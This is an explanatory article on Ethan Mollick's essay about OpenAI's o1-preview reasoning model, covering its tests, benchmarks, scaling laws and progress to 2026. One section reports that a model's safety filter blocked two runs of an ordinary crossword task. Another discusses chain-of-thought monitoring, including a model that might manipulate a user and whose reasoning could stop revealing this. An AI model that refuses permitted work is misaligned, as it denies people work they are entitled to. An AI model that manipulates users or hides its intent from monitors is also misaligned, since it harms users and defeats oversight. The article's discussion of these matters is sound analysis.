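# Ethan Mollick's "Something New" essay on OpenAI's o1 and reasoning models

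## The essay, its author and how o1 works

"Something New: On OpenAI's 'Strawberry' and Reasoning" is an essay by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. It appeared in September 2024 in Mollick's newsletter, One Useful Thing. The essay discusses o1-preview, an early version of o1, a large language model that OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released o1-preview, code-named "Strawberry", on 12 September 2024. Such systems are now usually called "reasoning models", and Mollick's essay was among the first accounts of using one by somebody outside OpenAI.

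Mollick writes mostly about what people can do with AI at work and in education. In *Welcome to One Useful Thing*, he describes the newsletter as a research-based view of AI's implications. He says he writes every post himself and asks an AI for feedback only once he has a complete draft. In his 2024 bestseller, *Co-Intelligence*, he urged readers to treat AI as a co-worker, co-teacher and coach. The title is his term for working back and forth with a chatbot, with the person guiding and correcting it. A successor, *Co-Existence*, came out on 20 October 2026.

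Mollick had access to the model before the public did, "for awhile" by his own account and for a few weeks according to the software developer Simon Willison. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024) is dated the day of the release and already quotes from one of Mollick's examples, so the essay must have gone up within about a day of the launch. Mollick discloses at the end that no AI company compensates him, that OpenAI did not see the text before publication or ask to, and that he did not know the release date in advance. But early access is itself a favor that OpenAI can grant or withhold, and no outsider could have had an essay ready at launch without it. The essay does not read much like an advertisement, since Mollick reports wrong answers and an invented crossword clue and says he prefers a competitor's model for some of his own work.

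Mollick argues that o1-preview is amazing, still limited, and a signal of where AI is heading. It amazes him on problems that need planning and repeated attempts, and his examples are a piece of software it built from two prompts and a hard crossword. He finds it no better a writer than GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, and still prone to errors and hallucinations (made-up content). He kept using Claude, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, to critique the style of his posts, but stopped using Claude for complex planning or problem solving. He writes that planning is a form of agency, and o1-preview did so much on its own that he felt his part in the work had shrunk. He expects more of this as AI systems become agents, able to carry out tasks of many steps with little human help. He ends by asking how people should adapt, but doesn't offer an answer.

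The claim that longer thinking is a second way to improve AI comes from *Scaling*, a separate post that Mollick published on One Useful Thing on 16 September 2024. *Something New* does not mention computing power.

### How o1 arrives at an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. To answer a question, an ordinary model computes a likely next token from the text so far, adds it to the end, and repeats the process on the longer text. It can't go back and delete anything, so if an answer starts from a wrong assumption, the rest has to build on it. Mollick's essay gives this as the reason such models fail at crosswords, where every entry constrains the others. Mollick also explains in One Useful Thing that a language model can "think" only while it is producing tokens.

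That suggests a remedy, which is to let the model write more before it answers. The intermediate steps it writes are its chain of thought. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Akkaya, one of the researchers behind o1, compared this to working with pencil and paper. If someone solves an integral and ends with the answer "1", the chain of thought is all the lines of simplification above it.

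Users could already get ordinary models to do something like this by asking. Willison traces the "think step by step" prompt to the May 2022 paper *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. In Mollick's more detailed version, the user tells the model to look up the data, consider the options, pick the best one and then write up the results. Such prompts improve accuracy, but they rely on what the model learned from worked solutions in its training text. They cannot do much for a model that is poor at detecting when an approach has failed.

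OpenAI trained o1 to produce a chain of thought before answering. Like other language models, o1 was first pre-trained on a large body of text. OpenAI's system card for o1 (2024), a safety report that accompanies the model, lists public web data, scientific literature, licensed archives and material made in-house. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. In outline, the model receives a problem and writes out a chain of thought and an answer. The training process scores the result and adjusts the model to make chains like the successful ones more likely, repeating this cycle many times. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), this training taught o1 to recognize and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when the current one was not working.

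OpenAI did not disclose which problems it used, how it scored the answers, or how long the training ran. When interviewers at Sequoia Capital asked how o1 worked, even in general terms, Akkaya said little more than that reinforcement learning trains the models to think. Metz (2024), in *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning*, describes a May 2023 paper in which the company rewarded a model for each correct step toward the solution of a math problem, not just for an accurate answer. OpenAI has since stated a different principle for its reasoning models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explains in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company tries to reward the outcome and leave the chain of thought itself unsupervised.

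Pachocki also writes that the first results that gave OpenAI confidence in the method came in mid-2023, in a research project called "RLSlow". He says he and a colleague spent that night at the office, thinking less about benchmark numbers or products than about the fact that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetime. He wrote this three years later in an essay that argues for extreme caution about AI, and that purpose may have influenced his account.

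His colleagues gave more technical recollections in the interview with Sequoia Capital. Hunter Lightman had spent most of two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make models better at math. He remembered a newly trained model that scored higher than any of the special-purpose systems the team had built. When the researchers read its chains of thought, they found that when it got stuck, it wrote that something was wrong and that it should take a step back. They called this backtracking, and Lightman had never expected to see it from a system that only predicts the next token. Noam Brown said the team had long discussed how to build in such behavior, and that it appeared when they tried having the model think for longer, more or less as a baseline.

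o1-preview can backtrack even though it cannot delete what it has written. A wrong guess stays in the chain of thought, but the model can write that the guess fails, try another, and begin its answer only when it has all of these attempts to draw on. Mollick's essay blurs this slightly by contrasting o1-preview with "LLMs" that cannot solve a puzzle by trying and rejecting answers. o1-preview is also a large language model and adds one token at a time.

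### What the user saw, and what OpenAI hid

The obvious change for ChatGPT users was the wait. OpenAI's documentation, which Willison quotes, gave a range from a few seconds to several minutes, and Mollick's crossword took 108 seconds. ChatGPT displayed a model-written summary of the reasoning, followed by the answer, while OpenAI kept the raw chain of thought hidden. Mollick writes of seeing the AI's thoughts and sifting through pages of its reasoning, but he was almost certainly reading this summary. His examples therefore show roughly what o1-preview tried, but not the raw chain of thought.

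Developers who used the model through OpenAI's programming interface, or API, could see its answers but not its reasoning tokens, which OpenAI still counted and charged for as output. OpenAI suggested allowing about 25,000 reasoning tokens for a prompt that would benefit from the new models, and raised the output limit to 32,768 tokens for o1-preview, twice the limit for GPT-4o. Willison was not at all happy to pay for a process whose key details he could not inspect, and saw this as a big step backwards for anyone building on these models.

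OpenAI still hides the raw reasoning tokens and still bills for them, according to its 2026 developer guide, *Reasoning models*, though developers can now request a summary. In one sample record in the guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were used for reasoning. OpenAI also warns that a request can use up its token allowance while the model is still reasoning, in which case the customer pays but receives no answer.

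At the launch, OpenAI gave three reasons for hiding o1's chain of thought: user experience, competitive advantage, and the wish to monitor its models. An unguarded chain of thought might reveal, for instance, that a model was trying to manipulate a user. If OpenAI trained the model to keep its chain acceptable to readers, the chain could stop revealing such things. So the company wanted to leave the chain alone, but did not want to show customers an uncensored one. In the same post, OpenAI describes teaching the model its safety rules and how to reason about them, which seems slightly at odds with leaving the chain alone. Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping other companies from training their models on o1's reasoning. Pachocki confirms that motive but ranks it second to monitoring. OpenAI did not rank its reasons in the 2024 post, so the ranking depends on his word.

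Monitoring works only if the chain is a true record of how the model reached its answer. OpenAI stated this assumption in its 2024 post and called it an open research question in the system card that December. By September 2026, Pachocki was reporting that the company could rely on monitoring less and less, partly because newer models are much smarter even without writing out their reasoning.

### Three models with similar names

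Mollick tested o1-preview, which accepted only text, not files, and could not browse the web. OpenAI (2024) said in its announcement that the advance was large enough to reset "the counter back to 1". Paying ChatGPT users could send it 30 messages a week at first, and 50 from 17 September.

A smaller model, o1-mini, came out on the same day. It went through the same reinforcement learning as o1, but OpenAI had focused its pre-training on science and mathematics, and it cost developers 80% less than o1-preview. In a post on o1-mini, OpenAI (2024) acknowledged that the trade-off was weak knowledge of dates, biographies and trivia.

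Most of the headline scores in OpenAI's September 2024 announcement came from the full o1, which was not yet available, rather than from the preview that people could use. The full model reached ChatGPT on 5 December. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches full o1 model with 34% reduced error rate* (2024) describes it as faster than the preview and able to analyze images; the 34% refers to major errors on difficult problems. Later that month, developers got a version that used on average 60% fewer reasoning tokens than o1-preview for a given request, according to OpenAI (2024). They could also set how long this version should think. OpenAI has since retired o1-preview and o1-mini from its API, so developers can no longer rerun Mollick's tests there on the model he used.

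Mollick inferred that o1-preview was built on GPT-4o. He first calls the model "seemingly based on GPT-4o", but a few paragraphs later he drops the "seemingly" and describes o1-preview as limited by the intelligence of GPT-4o, its underlying model. OpenAI compared the two models at length in its launch posts without naming one as the base of the other. Mollick was more careful in his post of 16 September, where he judged o1-preview to be probably of GPT-4's generation by size and noted that OpenAI had revealed nothing specific.

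### What "thinking" means here

In its announcement, OpenAI says the models think through problems "much like a person would". Mollick puts "think" in quotation marks in the essay. In One Useful Thing four days after the release, he adds that the AI "doesn't think in any real sense", but that the process is easier to explain with a little anthropomorphizing. He doesn't argue for the claim that the AI doesn't think, and his explanation doesn't depend on it. Willison similarly objected to "reasoning", a term he thinks has no robust definition for language models, though he allowed that it conveyed the kind of problem OpenAI was trying to solve.

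When Sequoia Capital asked Brown what reasoning is, he defined it by the kind of problem it helps with. Only some problems benefit from more time. Someone who has forgotten the capital of Bhutan won't recall it by thinking for two years, but someone solving a Sudoku can go through the possibilities and will easily recognize the right one. For Brown, reasoning is what helps with problems like Sudoku, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one. He did not claim that this was the canonical definition. One can apply it to o1 without deciding what goes on inside the model or whether it has a mind, because o1's "thinking" is the text it produces before the answer, and one can measure whether more of that text helps.

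o1's resemblance to a person still has limits. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Lightman recalled that the model earned half credit on one problem that the human contestants did badly on, but could barely start another that they handled well.

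## What the essay's tests of o1 showed

Mollick's main test of o1-preview, described in One Useful Thing, was part of a very hard crossword. He typed out eight clues from the upper left corner and gave them to both o1-preview and Claude.

### The crossword

Crossword entries share letters, so a solver often has to guess an answer and later undo it. Suppose two three-letter entries start in the same square, with the clue "Household pet" going across and "Small bed" going down. DOG fits the first clue, but then the bed would have to begin with D, and no such bed comes to mind. The solver replaces DOG with CAT, and COT fits. Both DOG and CAT match "Household pet" equally well, so the solver needs the crossing word to choose between them. In a full grid, each entry crosses several others, so one wrong guess can lead to errors throughout a corner.

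This happened to Claude, which answered STAR for 1 down, "Galaxy cluster", tried to fit the other answers around it, and did not come close to solving the puzzle. o1-preview spent its 108 seconds proposing and rejecting answers, but it also took the clue literally. It tried the names of galaxy clusters and settled on COMA, a real one. The clue refers to Samsung's Galaxy phones, and the answer is APPS. Mollick had also missed this, and calls the puzzle "rather unfair".

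o1-preview then got entries that crossed COMA wrong, partly because it made them agree with that earlier mistake. It gave CONS for 1 across, OUCH for 12 across and MUSICIANS for 15 across, which begin with C, O and M. With APPS in that column, they would have to begin with A, P and P.

Mollick then told o1-preview that 1 down was APPS. About a minute later it had solved all the clues he had given it, but had also made up a clue for 23 across.

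That hint helped a lot because it corrected the letters that the crossing entries had to match and removed the need to solve the trick that both the model and Mollick had missed. *Darmok* (Chatterjee, 2026), a paper on an automated solver for British cryptic crosswords, found that more recent models solved 33 to 50 percentage points more of the clues once they had at least three letters of the answer. APPS gave o1-preview only one letter in each crossing entry, but it also removed a wrong one.

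Mollick does not report giving Claude the hint, so o1-preview's complete solution can't be compared with a Claude attempt under the same conditions. On the only attempt he describes for both models, both got 1 down wrong. GPT-4o would have been a better comparison, since he believed o1-preview was built on it, but he doesn't report trying it on the puzzle. The same issue came up in the comments on One Useful Thing, where one reader wrote that o1 had solved a Sudoku in a few minutes and another replied that the free version of ChatGPT could do it too.

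The crossword is still good evidence that o1-preview could search for an answer in a way Claude did not. Mollick could watch it try and reject candidate answers, and one example is enough to show that a system can do something. Measuring how reliably it does so would take many puzzles and repeated runs, and Mollick reports one run of each prompt on one corner of one puzzle.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *CrossWordBench*, generating 100 English puzzles on 7-by-7 grids and 100 on 14-by-14 grids. They measured the share of words each model got right and the share of crossings where its across and down answers had the same letter. On the small grids, GPT-4o got 41% of the words right, and its answers agreed at 29% of the crossings. o3-mini, a later reasoning model from OpenAI, got 59% of the words right, and its answers agreed at 89% of the crossings. Its improvement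 over GPT-4o was much larger in consistency than in correctness, which is roughly the COMA problem again.

Training a model to reason doesn't automatically make it good at crosswords. On the large grids, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode off each got about 45% of the words right, though o3-mini's answers still agreed with each other more often. One reasoning model trained mainly on mathematics did badly on every measure.

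### The teaching simulator

Before the crossword, Mollick describes a more practical task. He asked o1-preview to work out how to build a teaching simulator with several AI agents, to consider the views of teachers and students, and to write the code. For inspiration, he pasted in the full text of a research paper he had co-written. His only other prompt was "build the full code".

Mollick shows the result in a video and says that such complex output is hard to evaluate, so he turned to a crossword, which has an answer key. To judge the simulator, someone would have to run it, check the code for mistakes, and find out whether anyone learns from using it. Mollick does not describe doing this, or giving the same prompts to another model. His example is good evidence of how much o1-preview would produce from a short request, but not of how good the simulator was.

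Mollick thought o1-preview was no better a writer than GPT-4o and a worse stylist than Claude. His comparison with GPT-4o fits OpenAI's own tests of the two models, in which human trainers read anonymized answers to difficult, open-ended prompts. The trainers preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, coding and math, but not for some language tasks.

### The claim about physics experts

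Mollick also writes that o1-preview can beat experts with PhDs at "extremely hard physics problems". He gives no source, but the claim matches a result in OpenAI's launch announcement on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level physics, chemistry and biology. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to take the test, and they scored just under 70%, according to a news report excerpted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*.

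OpenAI published separate scores for o1-preview and for the full o1. The percentages below are for a single attempt at each question.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, all subjects | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| AIME 2024 (math competition) | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
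| Codeforces (programming contests), percentile among human competitors | 11th | 62nd | 89th |

Mollick's claim does not depend on the unreleased model, because o1-preview scored 89.4% in physics. But the experts' score covers physics, chemistry and biology together, and OpenAI's announcement gives no separate figure for the physicists. Physics was by far the model's best subject, and in chemistry and biology o1-preview scored below the experts' overall average. OpenAI cautioned that the result did not mean that o1 was more capable than a PhD in all respects, only that it was better at some problems that a PhD should be able to solve. Mollick's sentence is fair as a description of performance on exam questions with known answers, but readers could easily take it as a claim about research.

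The difference between the two versions matters more in mathematics. On AIME, an exam for the strongest American high school students, the full o1 solved 74% of the problems and o1-preview only 45%. OpenAI opens its announcement by placing o1 among the top 500 students in the country. That claim is based on a score of 93%, which OpenAI obtained by generating 1,000 answers per problem and ranking them with a learned scoring function. ChatGPT users who tried o1-preview that month were using the weaker version and got one answer per problem.

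### Other tests in September 2024

The mathematician Terence Tao tried o1 on a challenging problem in complex analysis. In remarks that Simon Willison (2024) quoted on 15 September, Tao said the model could reach a correct and well-written solution if he gave it a lot of hints and prodding, but it did not come up with the key ideas on its own and made some non-trivial mistakes. He compared the experience to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", and said earlier models had been closer to an actually incompetent one. On the crossword, o1-preview similarly did well once a person supplied the idea it was missing.

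Other users posted failures, and Tangermann's *OpenAI's New "Strawberry" AI Is Still Making Idiotic Mistakes* collected several, including illegal chess moves, a botched puzzle about taking sheep across a river, and wrong counts of the letter R in "strawberry". People tend to share mistakes that amuse them, so such a collection is no better a guide to reliability than Mollick's one puzzle. The most informative report came from a user who repeated a logic puzzle from OpenAI's own demonstration and found that o1-preview got it wrong 75% of the time. But the reviewer in Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* found it surprisingly hard to write puzzles that o1 could not solve.

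The most systematic test of planning came from Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* ("LRM" stands for "large reasoning model"). They had introduced the PlanBench test in 2022 and had since used it to argue that language models plan poorly. In its best-known problems, called Blocksworld, the model must rearrange blocks into given stacks by moving one block at a time. The standard set has 600 problems with three to five blocks, which take 2 to 16 steps to solve.

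o1-preview solved 97.8% of these. The best earlier model, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, had managed 62.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet between 55% and 58% depending on the prompt. Valmeekam and colleagues then gave o1-preview the same problems in a disguised vocabulary, known as Mystery Blocksworld, where familiarity with text about stacking blocks is little help. It solved 52.8%, while no earlier model had reached 5%. In case the disguise had found its way into o1's training data, they made a new one out of random strings. o1-preview still solved 37.3%, and earlier models had solved none.

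o1-preview did much worse on longer problems. It solved 23.6% of 110 problems with 6 to 20 blocks, each needing at least 20 steps, even though they were not disguised. The researchers also changed 100 of the easier problems to make them impossible. o1-preview recognized only 27 of them as impossible, and for 54 it produced a full plan that could not work. It also cost about $42 per 100 problems, against 65 cents for GPT-4o. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 standard problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each and guaranteed that its plans were correct.

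In October the same group published a follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), which tested o1-preview on 200 problems in another domain, Logistics. The model solved 94% of them, but 52% when they were disguised. The group also paired o1 with a program that checks every plan and accepts only correct ones. This improved the results and guaranteed that any accepted plan was correct, which o1 alone could not do.

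In interpreting these figures, the researchers stressed cost and the lack of guarantees. The November 2024 forum post *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* accused them of shifting their standards and took the jump in scores on disguised problems as significant evidence that language models are capable of general reasoning. The post is more convincing on whether o1-preview could plan at all, since a model that relied only on remembered text about blocks should have failed once the words changed. But anyone who needed a correct plan had good reason to prefer Fast Downward.

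### Where reasoning models stand in late 2026

These results are all out of date. On 10 October 2026, Chatterjee ran Darmok alongside the human competitors at the *Times* Crossword Championship in London, outside the official standings. It solved all seven puzzles without an error and finished ahead of every human in every round. The puzzles were cryptic crosswords, whose clues are written to mislead, much as "Galaxy cluster" is.

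Darmok combines several AI models, but Chatterjee later also tested single models on the championship puzzles, running each puzzle three times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed all 21 runs perfectly, in a median time of four and a half minutes. Claude Fable 5 completed 19, and its safety filter blocked the other two. Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed 15 and used up its token allowance on the rest. Chatterjee calculates that even 21 perfect runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 13%, so a single run in 2024 could show little about reliability.

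In planning, too, the best models have moved far beyond o1-preview. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tests models on 360 newly generated problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 without tools, while the best conventional planner, limited to 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory, solved 234. Gemini still solved 231 when every name was replaced by a random string. It used vastly more computing power than the planners, so the objection about cost still stands.

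Not every recent model plans this well. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of a sample of Mystery Blocksworld problems, while GPT-5.4 solved only 33%. GPT-5.4's score is lower than o1-preview's in 2024, though the two teams used different prompts and samples. A system in which GPT-5.4 translated the problems for a conventional planner, and AI agents corrected the translation, solved them all. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that longer reasoning made smaller open models better at checking individual steps, but hardly better at judging whether a goal was reachable. o1-preview had a similar weakness when it wrote plans for impossible problems.

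The change in mathematics has been even larger. By March 2026 Tao was calling current models "ready for primetime", according to *Terence Tao*, an article on OpenAI's site. In September 2024, Noam Brown of OpenAI had suggested that future models might think for weeks, and asked what people would pay for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The AI critic Gary Marcus replied, "This is not realistic," as Tangermann reported at the time. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

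Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument, rather than as a conventional paper (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct, having confirmed that it proves exactly the standard statement of the Riemann Hypothesis and run it through several independent checking programs (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Rubinstein separately compiled all 175,187 files and ran two checkers, with no errors (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

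The checkers examine only the finished argument in a proof of this kind, so the number of wrong turns the model took doesn't matter. But the checkers don't explain the argument. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers with the help of several AI models, and the 265-page draft of 22 November still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove.

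## Longer thinking as a second way to improve AI

In his One Useful Thing post of 16 September 2024, Mollick wrote that until that month AI had improved largely because companies trained bigger models on more data. With o1-preview, OpenAI had found another way to improve AI, by letting a finished model do more computing on each answer. Mollick describes a "scaling law" for each method. He admits that the term sounds grander than it is, since it refers to an observed relation between the amount of computing used and how well a model performs.

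### The first law: more training

A model's parameters are the adjustable values it uses to predict the next token. A larger model has more of them, usually learns from more text, and takes more computation to train. The unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. According to the first scaling law, more training compute gives a more capable model. But Mollick says a much better model needs roughly ten times the data and computing power, which also means roughly ten times the money.

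His example is BloombergGPT, which the financial data company Bloomberg trained on a large store of its own data with about 2 × 10²³ operations. GPT-4 generally beat it on financial tasks, although OpenAI had not trained GPT-4 for finance. GPT-4's training took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times as many. Mollick also cites an experiment in which translators worked with models of different sizes. For every tenfold increase in a model's training compute, they finished 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations.

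He sorted the leading models into rough generations, and stressed that the labels were his own.

| Generation | Period | Training compute (operations) | Training cost | Examples in the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen1 | 2022 | under 10²⁵ | $10 million or less | GPT-3.5 |
| Gen2 | 2023–2024 | 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | $100 million or more | GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Gen3 | "2025?-2026?" | 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ | $1 billion or more | GPT-5 and Grok 3, both still planned |
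| Gen4 | in "a couple of years" | no figure | perhaps over $10 billion | none |

Mollick thought o1-preview was probably a Gen2 model by training size, yet in some areas it did far better than other Gen2 models, which the first scaling law couldn't explain.

### The second law: more thinking

The second law is that the longer a model thinks, the better its answer. A longer chain of thought takes more inference compute. Mollick writes that this law, like the first, "seems to have no limit" but is exponential, so further improvement requires ever longer thinking. This reminds him of the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that needed 7.5 million years to answer the ultimate question.

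The evidence was a pair of charts in OpenAI's launch announcement. Both show o1's score on the AIME mathematics exam, one against training compute and the other against inference compute. In February 2025, in a post on Claude 3.7 and Grok 3 in One Useful Thing, Mollick wrote that they "may be the two most important graphs in AI". Each has a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which every equal step to the right multiplies the computing work by the same factor, and on each the points lie close to a straight line. As a formula:

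score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Here *b* is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds, so gaining *d* points requires multiplying the compute by 10 to the power *d*/*b*. The line can't go on forever, because no model can score above 100%, so "no limit" can only describe the middle of the range.

### What thirty more points would cost

Suppose a model scores 50 on a test at one cent per question, and each tenfold increase in inference compute adds 10 points. A score of 60 then costs 10 cents per question, 70 costs $1, and 80 costs $10, which is 1,000 times the cost of scoring 50.

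That cost is for one model at one moment, and later models reach the same score for less. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. At that rate, offsetting a thousandfold increase in cost takes about 2.7 years (log 1,000 ÷ log 13). An 80-point answer that costs $10 today would then cost a cent.

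The calculation assumes that the cost falls at a constant rate, but the decline slows over time. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the slower rate, a thousandfold fall would take almost four and a half years. The cost falls 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics problems and 7- to 10-fold on game-based puzzles. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models, which would lengthen the wait to between three and a little over four years. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article asked how much of the decline comes from investors subsidizing prices, since AI companies sell at a loss.

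### Toby Ord's objection to the charts

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord thought many people were excited about OpenAI's two charts because they misread them. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, published by Forethought in January 2025, he pointed out that a logarithmic scale usually goes on the vertical axis, where it makes explosive growth look modest. On the horizontal axis, it instead makes an exponentially rising cost look like steady progress. On an ordinary axis, the expensive points would run off the page.

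The objection doesn't apply to Mollick's September post, where he told readers that the computing required grows exponentially. It fits his February post better, where he compares the second law to giving a smart person "a few extra minutes to solve a puzzle" and doesn't indicate how fast the required computing grows.

Ord also noticed that brute force produces much the same line. The paper *Large Language Monkeys* had ordinary models attempt each problem up to thousands of times and kept the best solution, and the results again rose roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Ord guessed that o1 did better than this because it had taken so long to develop, but he found little evidence of it in OpenAI's published data.

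His most striking case was o3, o1's successor, on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that most people find simple. The version that scored 88% used more than 1,000 times as much inference compute as the cheapest version of o1. It cost about $3,000 per task, which an untrained person would do for $3. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for this benchmark, and the published results never compared the two models at equal cost. Ord assumed that costs would fall fourfold a year, so a thousandfold drop would take about five years. In his view, OpenAI had shown what would be affordable in 2030, and people had mistaken it for three months of progress.

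Ord was right about the charts, but his estimate of five years now looks too long. Roodman and Bye estimate that in January 2025 a model from the o3 series could score 75% on the GPQA Diamond science test for 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents, about 725 times less. If the cost had fallen fourfold a year, it would have dropped only eightfold in that time. Unlike ARC-AGI, GPQA is a multiple-choice test, so this doesn't prove that the cost of solving ARC-AGI's puzzles fell equally fast.

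### Separating the training from the thinking

In the comments on One Useful Thing, one of Mollick's readers dismissed o1 as a chain-of-thought prompt that OpenAI had sold as a major innovation. Another replied that OpenAI had probably let the model attempt problems with known answers and trained it on the reasoning that worked. The most precise comment was that Mollick had left out a major part: OpenAI had devoted extra training compute to teaching the model to use inference compute better, so that its chain of thought would help more often and mislead it less often.

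The omission caused a mistake later. In February 2025 Mollick described the chart of training compute as showing that larger models are more capable, but the chart doesn't measure model size. It tracks o1's score as OpenAI increased the compute for reinforcement learning (RL), as Ord explains in *How Well Does RL Scale?* So computing power can be used for three things, pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference. The charts cover only the last two, while Mollick's first law is mostly about pre-training.

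In that essay, from October 2025, Ord tried to work out how much each of the newer two had contributed. With the length of the chain of thought held fixed, reinforcement learning brought a notable improvement. It also let the model productively use chains about 30 times longer, and these longer chains contributed much more. The difference affects who pays, because chains 30 times longer multiply the cost of every answer by 30, while a company pays for training only once. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning added something like 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models.

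He then compared the slopes of the two charts. Increasing inference compute 100-fold took o1 from about 20% to 80% on AIME, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. That is three times as steep as in the hypothetical example above, so going from 50 to 80 would take only ten times as much compute. Increasing reinforcement learning compute 100-fold took the score from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the slope. Going from 20% to 80% that way would take about 10,000 times the compute. A chart from the launch of o3 is roughly consistent with this, with four tenfold increases taking the score from 26% to 88%.

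Scaling up reinforcement learning still improved models for little extra compute, because companies had started with so little of it. Ord thought this was about to end. A chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that by July 2025 it was using as much compute on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on pre-training. From there, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would raise total training compute 5.5-fold, from 1 + 1 units to 1 + 10. That would leave longer thinking as the main use for more computing power, which Ord regards as giving a model more time rather than more intelligence.

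Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this, including that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely through longer chains of thought. It is more skeptical of the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and Ord estimated the slopes from a small number of points. In one study at a much smaller scale, a better training method more than doubled the slope. Epoch AI also points out that reinforcement learning enables models to do some tasks they could not have done before with any amount of thinking, so the two kinds of compute are not fully interchangeable.

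Its other reply is about cost. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell to about a third in eight months. The second law doesn't predict that a better model may reach the same score with much less thinking, because it only describes what happens when one model thinks for longer.

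Ord's slopes are rough estimates, but nobody outside the companies has much better data, and his division of the credit has held up. His forecast is harder to judge. AI has kept improving at mathematics since October 2025, but the companies don't publish how much of the improvement came from more reinforcement learning and how much from longer thinking.

### Tasks without an answer key

If OpenAI trained o1 on problems with known answers, longer thinking might help mainly with problems of that sort. Mollick had already limited his praise to "narrow areas" in his September post, and OpenAI's own trainers had not preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for some language tasks. There is good reason to expect this, because a model solving a crossword can detect when two entries clash, but it has fewer signs that it should start again when a paragraph is dull or a translation is slightly wrong.

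The major successes of 2025 were in fields where answers can be marked right or wrong. Willison recorded that OpenAI and Google both reached gold-medal standard in the International Math Olympiad and the International Collegiate Programming Contest. In the programming contest, OpenAI's system solved 11 of the 12 problems on its first submission and the hardest one on its ninth.

Medicine is a partial counterexample. *What just happened* (Mollick, 2024) cites a working paper by researchers from Harvard, Stanford and elsewhere, who found o1-preview better than physicians and earlier models at several kinds of clinical reasoning, including diagnosis. These tasks are very different from competition mathematics, but a comparison between different models can't show how much of the gain came from thinking for longer.

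In the same post, Mollick describes two tests of his own. He gave o1 a paper that had caused a scare about black plastic kitchen utensils and asked it to check the math. It immediately found a tenfold multiplication error that reviewers had missed and other models did not find. Then, at a colleague's suggestion, he asked o1-pro, a more powerful version, for a new proof of a theorem about neural networks. Proofs are among the most checkable kinds of answer, but neither he nor the experts who looked at this one could tell at first glance whether it was right, and it turned out to contain errors.

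According to Epoch AI, much of the effort in reinforcement learning since o1 and o3 has gone into fields other than math and coding, but the published measurements have not expanded to match. Roodman and Bye's five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, and Ord's cover mathematics, science, programming and puzzles. Neither set includes writing or translation. The translator experiment that Mollick cites was about training compute, so it supports the first law but is not evidence about the second. The objection therefore still applies to writing and translation.

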